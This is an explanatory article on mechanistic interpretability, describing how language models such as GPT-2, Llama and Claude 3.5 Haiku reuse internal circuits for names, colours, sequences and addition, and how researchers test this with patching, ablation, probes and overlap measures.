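# How language models do arithmetic, counting and search with circuits built for other things

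## What it means for a language model to reuse a circuit

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Developers don't program it to add, count or search, but trained models can do all three to some degree. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (numbers set during training), usually answers correctly when asked which month is six months after August. It might have a mechanism just for months, learned from text about calendars, that steps around a cycle of twelve. Or it might treat August as 8, add 6, and convert 14 to February, using whatever mechanism it uses for ordinary sums. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that this model uses addition.

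If a language model uses the same mechanism for sums, dates and clock times, a fault in that mechanism should show up in all three. Studying it on one task also helps researchers understand the others, whereas separate mechanisms would each need their own study.

### The parts of a model

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. Each layer of the model in turn reads this vector and adds to it.

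Each layer contains attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Without them, nothing about "August" or "six" could reach the end of the question, where the answer has to appear. MLP neurons work on one position at a time. Each fires when the vector at that position matches some pattern, and then adds a fixed vector of its own. The neurons of one layer together form an MLP block. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to pick the next token. One run through the layers, called a pass, produces one token.

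A circuit is a small set of a model's parts, with the connections between them, that accounts for most of the model's behaviour on some task. Even GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 32,491 connections between its heads and MLP blocks. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) looked for circuits that kept 1 or 2% of these connections while preserving at least 85% of the model's performance.

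### Dedicated mechanisms, borrowed routines and written-out procedures

Training produces every circuit in a language model, mostly from the same mix of text, so a dedicated circuit can't be defined as one that somebody built for its task. Circuits can differ in which tasks they serve now and which tasks they formed for, meaning the tasks whose examples shaped them during training.

A dedicated mechanism is a circuit that formed through training on one task and serves only that task. A borrowed routine is a circuit that the model uses for one task but that also serves other tasks, and may have formed for them. Llama's addition circuit is a borrowed routine when the model uses it to work out months. A separate circuit for stepping through the calendar would be a dedicated mechanism.

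Models can also work a problem out in writing. A model asked to multiply two long numbers may write the partial products line by line, and its later passes take those lines as input. In this written-out procedure, the text shows the method, and the intermediate results are stored there instead of in the residual stream. A single pass still produces each token, so the model still needs circuits, but each one computes a much smaller step.

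The strongest models of late 2026 solve research-level problems in mathematics, using long written working and tools such as programs they write and run. Most studies of circuits look at answers given in a single pass, mainly by open models of up to about 70 billion parameters, plus Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. A model whose circuit adds unreliably in one pass can still be good at sums if it can do them in writing. The newest models also may not contain the same circuits as the older ones that researchers have studied.

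### How researchers test what a part does

The main tool is activation patching. The researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies some internal activity from one run into the corresponding place in the other, and checks whether the output changes. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did this with unfinished sentences that name Mary once and John twice, such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They used a fully trained model with 160 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers also released copies saved during training. The score for Mary minus the score for John averaged 3.79. They then replaced the residual stream at the second "John" with the one at "Alice" from a prompt in which Alice gave the drink, in three of the model's twelve layers. The average fell to −0.33, so the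 model had been relying on something at that position to choose Mary.

But a patch can have this effect just by disrupting the model's computation. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the activity from "Alice" with random numbers of the same overall size, the average fell to −0.34, almost the same as before. The experiment therefore shows where the information the model needs is, but not what that information is. Patching gives much stronger evidence when the researcher predicts a specific new answer and the model then gives it, because random numbers would almost never produce that answer.

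Ablation is a cruder method, in which the researcher switches a component off and measures what the model can no longer do. The obvious way to do this is to set the component's output to zero, but zero may be so far outside the component's normal range that the model breaks even if the component was unimportant. Many researchers therefore substitute the component's average output over many prompts.

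Switching off a head can give a misleading picture of what it does if the head has more than one function. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared two kinds of heads that might help models learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it, while function-vector heads carry a compact summary of the task. Across the 12 models studied, switching off induction heads seemed to hurt performance, but some of those heads were also function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt left the strongest function-vector heads on, switching off induction heads in models above a billion parameters did about as little harm as switching off random heads. In those larger models, the harm first attributed to losing induction heads therefore came mostly from losing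 function-vector heads.

A linear probe is a simple formula, fitted to a model's activations, that recovers some quantity from them, such as the sum of two numbers in the prompt. Because probing doesn't interfere with the model, a successful probe proves that the information is present but not that the model uses it. Feucht and colleagues, who relied on probes for part of their work, therefore also altered the quantities their probes had found and checked that the model's answers changed to match.

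### Measuring what two circuits have in common

Once researchers have a circuit for each of two tasks, they can simply count. Circuit overlap, also known as intersection over union or the Jaccard index, is the number of components that belong to both circuits divided by the number that belong to at least one:

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Overlap scores range from 0 for circuits with nothing in common to 1 for identical circuits. Some researchers count shared connections instead of shared components, which tends to give lower scores.

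Cross-task faithfulness is a test of whether the circuit for one task can do the work of another. It needs pairs of inputs for task A: a clean one, and a corrupted one that differs just enough to change the right answer. The researcher runs the model on the clean input, but everywhere outside the circuit for task B substitutes the activity from the corrupted input. If B's circuit contains what task A needs, the model should still answer correctly. In the form that Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, give for their comparison of arithmetic with language, the score is

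F(A, B) = (mixed − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

averaged over all the pairs. "Clean" and "corrupted" stand for the untouched model's scores on the two inputs, and "mixed" for its score when only B's circuit carries clean activity. A value of 1 means that B's circuit alone preserves the model's full performance on A, and 0 means that it preserves none. Since a circuit seldom reproduces even its own task perfectly, Kisako and colleagues often divide the result by F(A, A), the score of A's own circuit.

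An invented example shows how overlap can miss a difference that faithfulness detects. Suppose a model's circuit for sums has 10 components, its circuit for months has 14, and 8 components belong to both. Together they contain 16 components, so the overlap is 8/16, or 0.5. Suppose also that the model scores 5 on clean month questions, −3 on corrupted ones, and 3 when only the sums circuit carries clean activity. The faithfulness of the sums circuit on months is then (3 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.75. If the model scores 6 on clean sums, −4 on corrupted ones, and −2 when only the months circuit carries clean activity, the faithfulness of the months circuit on sums is (−2 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.2. The sums circuit recovers most of the model's performance on months, but the months circuit lacks something that sums require. Overlap doesn't show this difference because it has the same value in both directions.

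Hanna and colleagues found a real case much like this in GPT-2 small. One task was to name the country a capital belongs to, and the other was to name the category a thing belongs to (diamonds are gems). The overlap in components between the two circuits was 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on categories, probably because the category circuit was much larger. Over all their pairs of tasks, component overlap and performance on the other task correlated strongly, at 0.86. Some correlation is expected, because circuits with almost nothing in common will fail on each other's tasks and near-identical ones will succeed. At moderate overlap, the number of shared components predicted little. Kisako and colleagues found that some circuits with few connections in common could still support each other's tasks, and suggest that a few heavily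 used connections account for much of the performance.

### Three grades of evidence for reuse

The weakest evidence that a model reuses a circuit is that two tasks share components. Stronger evidence is that a researcher can patch activity from one task into the other and get the predicted result. The strongest is that the circuit existed before the model learned the second task.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, based an early claim of reuse on finding 25 of 32 attention heads in common between two tasks. How strongly this supports reuse depends on how much any two circuits would overlap. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this in five models on six tasks, including addition, name tracking and school science questions. When they used one standard method to find circuits made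 of whole heads and MLP blocks, the circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Switching off a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit. For the same task, the circuits found by this method and a second one had an overlap of only 0.23.

When the units were single neurons rather than whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the circuits for nearly all pairs of tasks shared almost nothing. Switching off a task's own circuit lowered performance by 29.4 points more than switching off another task's. Two tasks can evidently use different neurons inside the same MLP block. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP blocks, which plausibly do general work that any task depends on. Addition stood out even when the units were heads and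 blocks. When Li and Subramani switched off the parts of its circuit that the other task's circuit lacked, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on other tasks. Shared heads and blocks are therefore a reason to look more closely, but not yet a sign that two tasks use the same method.

Transfer between tasks is stronger evidence of reuse. Feucht and colleagues patched activity from a sum such as 6 + 8 into month questions and got February. When they patched activity from "six months after August" into sums, they got 14. The number 14 isn't a month and doesn't appear in the question, so the model probably computed the sum on the way to its answer. Transfer doesn't show how the adding circuit developed. The model may have learned it on sums and later used it for dates, or learned it on both from the start.

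Researchers rarely test the order in which a model learned its tasks. Ordinary training text mixes sums, dates and everything else, so there is often no clear moment when a model has learned one task and not yet the other, and many developers release only the finished model. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, set the order themselves by training models first on formal languages, which are artificial strings that follow strict rules, and then on natural language. Attention heads acquired in the first stage remained crucial to the models' later performance on syntax tests. This is about as direct as evidence of reuse gets, though it concerns grammar, not arithmetic.

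Other researchers reconstruct the order in which circuits formed from checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads and lost the old role as the new one grew; no head changed in the opposite direction. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) describes a neuron that responds to German text and circuits for common German sequences. The neuron and the circuits formed separately early in training and only gradually came to depend on each other. In seven of Yin and Steinhardt's twelve models, no head ranked in the top 2% for both roles at the end of training, so counting the heads shared by the finished circuits would have missed the connection between them.

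Comparing checkpoints also requires deciding what counts as the same circuit. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) follows three models of about a billion parameters. All three could do induction early in training, but the heads responsible changed substantially afterwards, and even some dominant heads lost the induction pattern. If a model later uses induction for something new, it may be unclear whether it is reusing the original circuit or a replacement.

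The parts of a single circuit can also develop at different times during training. Dahiya and Blondin found that the heads that copy the repeated name were already active at step 2,000 of 143,000 in their small Pythia model, when the model preferred the right name only 32% of the time. The head that suppresses the repeated name developed later. Disrupting the activity at the second "John" improved the model's answers at step 2,000, but it ruins the finished model's answers.

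### The comparison with brains

Neuroscientists have a similar debate. Stanislas Dehaene's neuronal recycling hypothesis concerns skills such as reading and arithmetic, which are too recent for evolution to have produced circuits for them. According to *The Neural Bases of Graphical Perception* (Ciccione and Dehaene, 2026), people can learn such skills only by partly repurposing older circuits. On this account, reading reuses circuits for recognising objects and faces, and arithmetic reuses circuits for estimating quantities. The older function sometimes suffers, as when reading competes with face recognition, but it doesn't have to.

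Anderson (2010), in *Neural reuse*, argues that brains commonly put existing circuits to new uses, both over evolution and within a lifetime, often without losing the old uses. He distinguishes what a region does at a low level, its "working", from the many "uses" the brain puts it to. In his review of 1,469 brain-imaging experiments, a typical region of the cortex was active in nine of eleven kinds of task, from vision to mathematics.

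Anderson's distinction between a brain region's working, the operation it performs, and its uses, the tasks that operation serves, fits language models well, since a reused circuit has one working and several uses. His imaging figures have the same weakness as a count of shared components, because a region that is active in nine kinds of task may be doing something different in each. However, brain researchers can tell which use came first much more easily than researchers who study language models. Writing is a recent invention, and people could recognise objects before they could read.

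Agrawal and Dehaene (2024), in *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, reproduced that order by taking networks that could already recognise images and retraining them to recognise written words. A small subset of units became specialised for the new script. The equivalent for the August question would be to teach a model sums before it had seen a calendar.

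## A name-tracking circuit that also picks out colours

The first detailed demonstration that a language model reuses a circuit came from tasks about names and colours, not arithmetic. In 2022 researchers worked out how a small model keeps track of who gave a drink to whom. A year later Merullo and colleagues found that a larger model used most of the same attention heads to name the colour of an object. They nearly doubled its accuracy on colours by making four more heads behave as they do with names.

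### Finding the name that appears once

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is Mary, and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The researchers traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which in turn identify the name that occurs twice, rule it out, and output the other one.

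The first step happens at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads there attend to the first "John", drawing information from that position, and record that the name has occurred before and where. Induction heads add to the same record. Elsewhere they promote the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, but in this circuit their output points to the first "John".

At the last word, "to", four inhibition heads read the record and pass it to the name-mover heads, which then attend less to both Johns. The record contains the repeated name and its position, and the position has the larger effect. In the third step, the name-mover heads attend mostly to "Mary". They raise the score of whatever name they attend to, so "Mary" gets the highest score.

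If the model depends on repetition to tell the names apart, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%.

When Wang and colleagues held all other heads at their average outputs, the circuit's 26 heads preserved 87% of the gap between the two names' scores, so they don't explain all of it. When the researchers switched off all the name-mover heads, the gap shrank by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. Some heads can therefore do a job that other heads normally do.

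Nainani and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, later searched for the circuit that handles sentences with both names repeated. They found that the model reused the same circuit for this harder task, with all 26 heads and all the original connections, plus 10 new connections when the second name appeared twice and 20 when it appeared three times.

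### From names to colours

GPT-2 small is poor at answering questions about colours, so Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium, a larger version, and first confirmed that it has the name circuit too. GPT-2 Medium also has a negative mover head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. In name sentences, this head attends to the repeated name, which helps the model avoid predicting it.

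A typical colour prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by a question about the pencil's colour. Each prompt starts with a worked example to show that the answer should be a colour. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing.

The colour circuit also begins with a repeated word. Duplicate-token and induction heads attend from the second "pencil" back to the first. Content-gatherer heads then bring information about the requested object to the end of the prompt, where mover heads copy a colour. To check the middle step, Merullo and colleagues blocked the content-gatherer heads from attending to the words of the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing, whereas blocking randomly chosen heads in the same layers left it at 49.9%.

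Repetition marks the word to avoid in a name sentence, but in a colour question it marks the object whose colour the model should copy. The two circuits still use largely the same heads to detect repetition and to copy, and these make up the 25 shared heads out of 32. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and the negative mover belong only to the name circuit, and three content-gatherer heads belong only to the colour circuit.

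### Repairing the colour circuit

The inhibition heads were active during colour questions but didn't help the model answer them. They spread their attention over all three colours, including the right one, and over the answer to the worked example. Replacing their activity with activity from another prompt slightly improved the model's scores. The negative mover attended mostly to the first token of the prompt, which usually means a head is idle.

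Merullo and colleagues then forced these four heads to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours (black and yellow in the pencil question). They changed nothing else in the model.

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The model still answered correctly every question that it had answered correctly before.

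The gain from the negative mover is unsurprising, since it lowers the score of anything it attends to and the researchers had made it attend to the wrong answers. The inhibition heads are more informative because they work mainly through the mover heads. In the name circuit, they reduce the mover heads' attention to the wrong name. Here they reduced the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours by 8.7% on average, while attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. The mover heads' contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

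The last stage of the name-tracking circuit therefore worked on colours, but it lacked a usable signal about which colours to suppress. A name sentence provides that signal by repeating the name to suppress. A colour question need not repeat any colour, so the model must first connect "pencil" with "blue" and then treat the other two colours as wrong. Merullo and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the model makes this connection too late. The content-gatherer heads are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the inhibition heads may run before the information about the object is ready. One mover head also caused some errors by copying "brown" too readily whenever it appeared.

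The researchers had to know the right answer to choose which colours the heads should attend to. The 93.7% therefore measures how well the rest of the circuit works when given the right signal, and GPT-2 Medium can't reach it unaided.

### Sequences and years

Two other early studies looked for reuse in tasks closer to arithmetic. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, compared how GPT-2 small continues digits, number words and months. Their prompts scattered the sequence through other text, for example by giving people's birth months in order. Four heads were important for all three kinds of sequence, and removing any one of them cut performance by 28% to 79%. One detects neighbouring members of a sequence, another carries that information to the end of the prompt, and a third attends to the latest member and promotes the next. Removing an MLP block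 late in the model cut performance by over 90%, and the right answer usually became the model's top prediction only after this block had run.

In Llama-2-7B, a model about sixty times larger, Lan and colleagues found heads with similar roles. They also switched off each full set of sequence heads, some 80 to 90 of the model's 1,024, and tested the model on other tasks. It failed on 92 to 100% of two-digit additions and subtractions, compared with 20 to 33% when they switched off 100 random heads. The model could still multiply, so the damage wasn't just general. The results for counting in larger steps are harder to interpret, because switching off the heads for counting in ones also ruined counting in twos and threes, even though the circuits they found for twos and threes overlapped little with those heads. Either their search missed parts of some circuits, or switching off so many heads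 damaged more than the circuit itself.

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. Several attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLP blocks of the last four layers raise the scores of later years. This circuit alone preserved 89.5% of the model's performance.

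They then tried the circuit on other prompts. It recovered 98.8% of performance when the sentence said that an event started in one year and ended in another, and 88.9% when the numbers were the lower and upper ends of a price range. On a rising list of years it recovered only 67.8%, but adding one MLP block and two heads raised this to 90.3%.

GPT-2 small also used the same circuit where it gave wrong answers. Given a war that ended in 1732 and asked when it started, the model used the circuit and predicted a later year. It made the same mistake with years BC, which count down. In a prompt of the form "1732 is smaller than 17", the circuit would have given a correct answer, but the model used different heads and MLP blocks and repeated 32. So you can't predict when a model will use a circuit just from knowing that it has one for the task. It is also unclear whether this circuit compares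 numbers in general, since its MLP blocks may have memorised which years come after each start year.

### Whether shared parts mean a shared method

Nearly all this work dates from 2022 and 2023, and most of it concerns models that were small even then. Merullo and colleagues saw the overlap shrink as models grew. Among the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on the answer in each task, names and colours shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several of the heads GPT-2 XL used for names still acted as mover heads on colour questions, though, so the two tasks may use similar steps carried out by different heads.

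The main objection is that the shared heads may do work that almost any task needs. Li and Subramani argue that neither Merullo nor Lan distinguished a shared method from generally useful parts. Li and Subramani's own circuits, made of whole heads and MLP blocks, overlapped heavily even between unrelated tasks.

Circuits of single neurons are specific to their task, but they change from one example to the next. Typically, 3.9% of the neurons in the circuit for one example recurred in at least half of the task's examples. For circuits of whole heads and MLP blocks, the figure was 88.6%, but those circuits are hardly specific to their task.

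The objection applies less directly to Merullo and colleagues than it first appears, because MLP blocks made up much of the overlap that Li and Subramani measured, whereas the count of 25 out of 32 covers only attention heads. Merullo and colleagues also traced circuits for two unrelated tasks in GPT-2 Medium. Of the 18 components in the circuit for later years, only 4 were in the colour circuit and 3 in the name circuit. Of the 16 in the circuit for capital cities, 4 were in both. But those circuits rely heavily on MLP blocks, so they were unlikely to match a list of heads. Merullo and colleagues had also chosen the colour task because it seemed to need a similar strategy to the name task.

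Other methods find much less overlap. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) reports a median overlap of 0.11 in connections between circuits for different language tasks. Kisako and colleagues found that circuits for arithmetic and for grammar shared few connections and did poorly on each other's tasks. So circuits don't always look alike, and how alike they look depends heavily on the units and the search method.

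A higher overlap score doesn't reliably indicate a shared method either. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) compared circuits for editing strings of symbols. Most pairs had an overlap between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting reached 0.36 to 0.42, but they did worse on other tasks than circuits that overlapped less.

Low overlap can also be misleading. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that had to copy a word from an earlier sequence. They varied only how common the words were. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits for words of different frequency had an average overlap of only 0.37, but two circuits extracted for words of the same frequency overlapped hardly more, at 0.39.

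The differences did not matter for what the circuits did. For example, connections that appeared only in the circuit for rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In every model but the smallest, the connections that most of the circuits shared alone recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small models in which they knew that two rules used different parts, and their tests detected the difference. They conclude that a search for circuits picks one of many sets of connections that work equally well. The figure of 25 out of 32 came from a single search per task, so nobody knows how much repeating the search would change it.

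Different circuits sometimes do work differently, even within one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task, such as name sentences with two people and with three. Of 136 pairs of circuits, 86 transferred in only one direction. Pairs that transferred both ways had a median overlap of 0.54, compared with 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. With a difference that small, overlap scores are little help in predicting whether one circuit can replace another.

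### How far the repair answers the objection

The repair experiment is better evidence than the count of shared heads because it tested a specific prediction. The inhibition heads turn the mover heads away from particular names. If they work the same way on colours, aiming them at black and yellow should turn the mover heads away from those colours, and it did. There would be no reason to expect this result if the inhibition heads were merely parts that every task needs, although removing them might still do harm. The connection between the two groups of heads therefore performs the same operation on names and colours.

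That operation may still be very general, because suppressing some candidates and copying the one that remains would help with any question whose answer is already in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues describe the circuit in much these terms. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) gives similar evidence from heads that make models favour words from the prompt. Searches on different tasks found different sets of heads, but the sets shared a core that worked across tasks. If so, the name circuit would be one use of a routine for choosing among words in the prompt. Li and Subramani would then be right that the shared parts are general-purpose, but some of those parts would have a specific job that researchers can identify.

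The repair is also less direct evidence about the 25 shared heads than about the four heads it changed. Those four were not part of the colour circuit, and the model wasn't using them successfully until the researchers intervened. The experiment shows that GPT-2 Medium could use its inhibition heads for colours, but the claim that it already reuses the 25 shared heads rests mostly on patching and on what they attend to. Both tasks also end with copying a word from the prompt, so part of the overlap may come from how the model produces its answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges the same difficulty when comparing two tasks that both end in yes or no.

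Even a head that two tasks share may carry different information in each. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters the same facts about which points in a small network were linked, and varied only whether the question asked about a direct link or a route through a third point. The same small change to a head affected later parts of the model differently depending on the question. In one model, its effect on a particular later head was more than twice as large for one question as for the other. In two of the models, Mohapatra and Bassett also altered early activity so that the model answered about a different link from the one in the written question, and the same later heads began to respond to that other link.

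Merullo and colleagues tested the name and colour circuits by setting the heads' attention by hand. A more direct test would copy activity from a name sentence into a colour question and predict which colour the model would then choose. Feucht and colleagues later ran this kind of test with sums and months.

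## How pretrained models add two numbers

To understand what Llama reuses when it works out a month by adding, we need to know how it adds. People learn to add column by column from the right, carrying a 1 when a column reaches ten. Llama-3.1-8B has no columns to work through because it reads and writes each number up to 999 as a single token. In models like this, researchers have found numbers stored as positions on circles, neurons that each detect a simple pattern, and separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. These findings are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest, but they differ on what happens when a sum needs a carry.

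### Adding on circles

Numbers can be placed on a clock face with ten positions, 0 to 9, according to their last digit, so 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9. Moving nine places forward from 6 goes past 0 to 5, the last digit of 36 + 59 = 95. Circles with 2, 5 and 100 positions work the same way.

| Positions on the circle | 36 | 59 | After adding | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | odd numbers |
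| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 95, 195 and so on |

Researchers call these positions Fourier features and the number of steps in a full turn the period. The smaller circles are useful because neighbouring positions on the circle of 100 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error in the model's internal values would turn 95 into 94 or 97. Neighbours are 36 degrees apart on the circle of 10 and on opposite sides of the circle of 2. The large circle can therefore provide the rough size of the answer, while the small ones determine which nearby number is right.

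Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found this division of labour in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). They fine-tuned the model on sums of numbers up to 260, in wordings such as "Put together 15 and 93", until it got 99.74% of unseen sums right. They measured how much each attention layer and MLP block changed the score of each possible answer. A position on a circle appears in these scores as a wave along the number line. For 15 + 93, the MLP block in layer 33 raised the scores of all the even numbers, and other layers produced waves of period 5 or 10. Most MLP blocks also raised the scores of numbers close to 108. Adding five of the waves together was enough to pick out 108.

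Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model needed these waves by filtering out either the long ones, which represent approximate size, or the short ones, which represent remainders.

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP blocks | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (rough size) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short (remainders) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The table gives the model's accuracy after the waves were removed. Without the long waves from the MLP blocks, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. Without the short waves from the attention layers, its answers were close but off by up to 5.

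### Where the circles come from

Zhou and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-2 XL on the same sums from a random start, with no ordinary text. It reached only 94.44% accuracy, had no circles, and often gave answers that were off by one.

The pretrained model already had the circles in its embeddings, the vectors that tokens start with before the first layer. To find out whether these were what the other copy lacked, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-2 small, which reached only 53.95% accuracy when trained from a random start. When they gave it pretrained embeddings, kept those fixed and trained everything else from scratch, accuracy rose to 100% in all five runs.

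This is one of the few experiments in which the order of learning is certain, because the embeddings existed before the new network was trained on any sums. The embeddings gave the network a way to represent numbers, but it still had to learn how to add them. The original training text also contained sums among its dates, prices and page numbers, and the experiment doesn't separate the influence of those sums from that of the other text. So it shows that good addition can depend on number representations learned from general text, but not that those representations formed for something other than arithmetic.

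GPT-2 XL's extra training on sums might also have changed how it adds, so Zhou and colleagues looked at two models without such training, GPT-J and Phi-2. They gave each model four worked examples in the prompt and found similar waves.

### From circles to a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without extra training: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each had to add two numbers below 100. They found that nine quantities describe most of what the models use from a number's vector. One is the number a itself, and the other eight are its positions on four circles:

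a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A point that moves along a line while going round a circle traces a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this representation a generalised helix. The line could help distinguish 95 from 195, which have the same position on all four circles.

They tested the helix by patching: they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with the one for the right number. At the layer where this worked best, it raised the right answer's score by 8.34. A vector rebuilt from only the helix's nine quantities raised it by 7.21. Rebuilding the vector from a standard nine-dimensional summary, chosen without any theory about numbers, raised it by 6.13, and using a polynomial in the first number raised it by 3.09.

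According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds in three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the end of the prompt. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and MLP blocks in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for possible answers. They call the method the Clock, a name other researchers had given to a similar method in small networks trained only on sums that wrap around.

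The middle stage is the actual addition, and they couldn't find out exactly how the MLP blocks do it. Turning one position on a circle by another requires something like the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

but they did not find the multiplications inside the model. What they have shown is that the two numbers' helices go in and the sum's helix comes out.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix also explained less of the activity at the end of the prompt than in the other two models, so Llama may add partly in some other way. It does use circles, since Feucht and colleagues found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in its calculations with months.

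A model could in principle add using only the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a very good line to GPT-J's number vectors and did the sums on it themselves. For sums up to 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. The circles seem to keep the model's imprecision from causing wrong answers.

### Neurons that detect simple patterns

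In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", made up of many neurons. Each neuron detects a simple pattern and slightly raises the scores of answers that fit it. In their view, models neither follow an algorithm nor remember every sum.

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B, a close predecessor of Llama-3.1-8B, and covered all four basic operations. For addition, six attention heads were enough to bring the necessary information to the last position. From layer 16 onwards, a linear probe could read the right answer there, and the MLP blocks in those layers did most of the remaining computation. About 200 neurons in each of these blocks, or 1.5% of the block, were enough for the model to add correctly.

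Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for all pairs of numbers up to 300 and sorted the neurons by the pattern they detect.

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | the result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | the first number is even |
| Digits | a number has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Equal numbers | both numbers are the same |

In 226 − 68, for instance, a range neuron raises the scores of all numbers from 150 to 180, and other neurons add small contributions until 158 has the highest score. A fifth type, which raises a few unrelated results at once, occurred only in division. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% fitted at least one type. The standard was fairly loose, since a neuron qualified if the pattern predicted 60% of the problems it responded to most.

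If the account is right, switching off the neurons for one pattern should mainly lower accuracy on problems that contain it. It did, but accuracy on those problems fell by only 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. Other patterns still supported the right answer, and some neurons didn't respond to every problem they should have. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers identified the patterns in a given problem and switched off neurons for several of them together. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The same happened in copies saved early in training, so the heuristics did not replace an earlier method of adding that the model could still use.

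We would also expect roughly this kind of neuron in a model that uses circles. A neuron that takes input from the circle of 10 will respond to certain last digits, and one that takes input from the circle of 100 will respond to a range of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark approximated the input to each of the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons with waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 plus a straight line. Putting these approximations into the model preserved about 75% of the performance that the real inputs gave.

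### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers built a substitute for the model's MLP layers out of 30 million features, which are easier to interpret. They then traced how features influenced one another and checked important steps by changing features in the real model. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from these successes.

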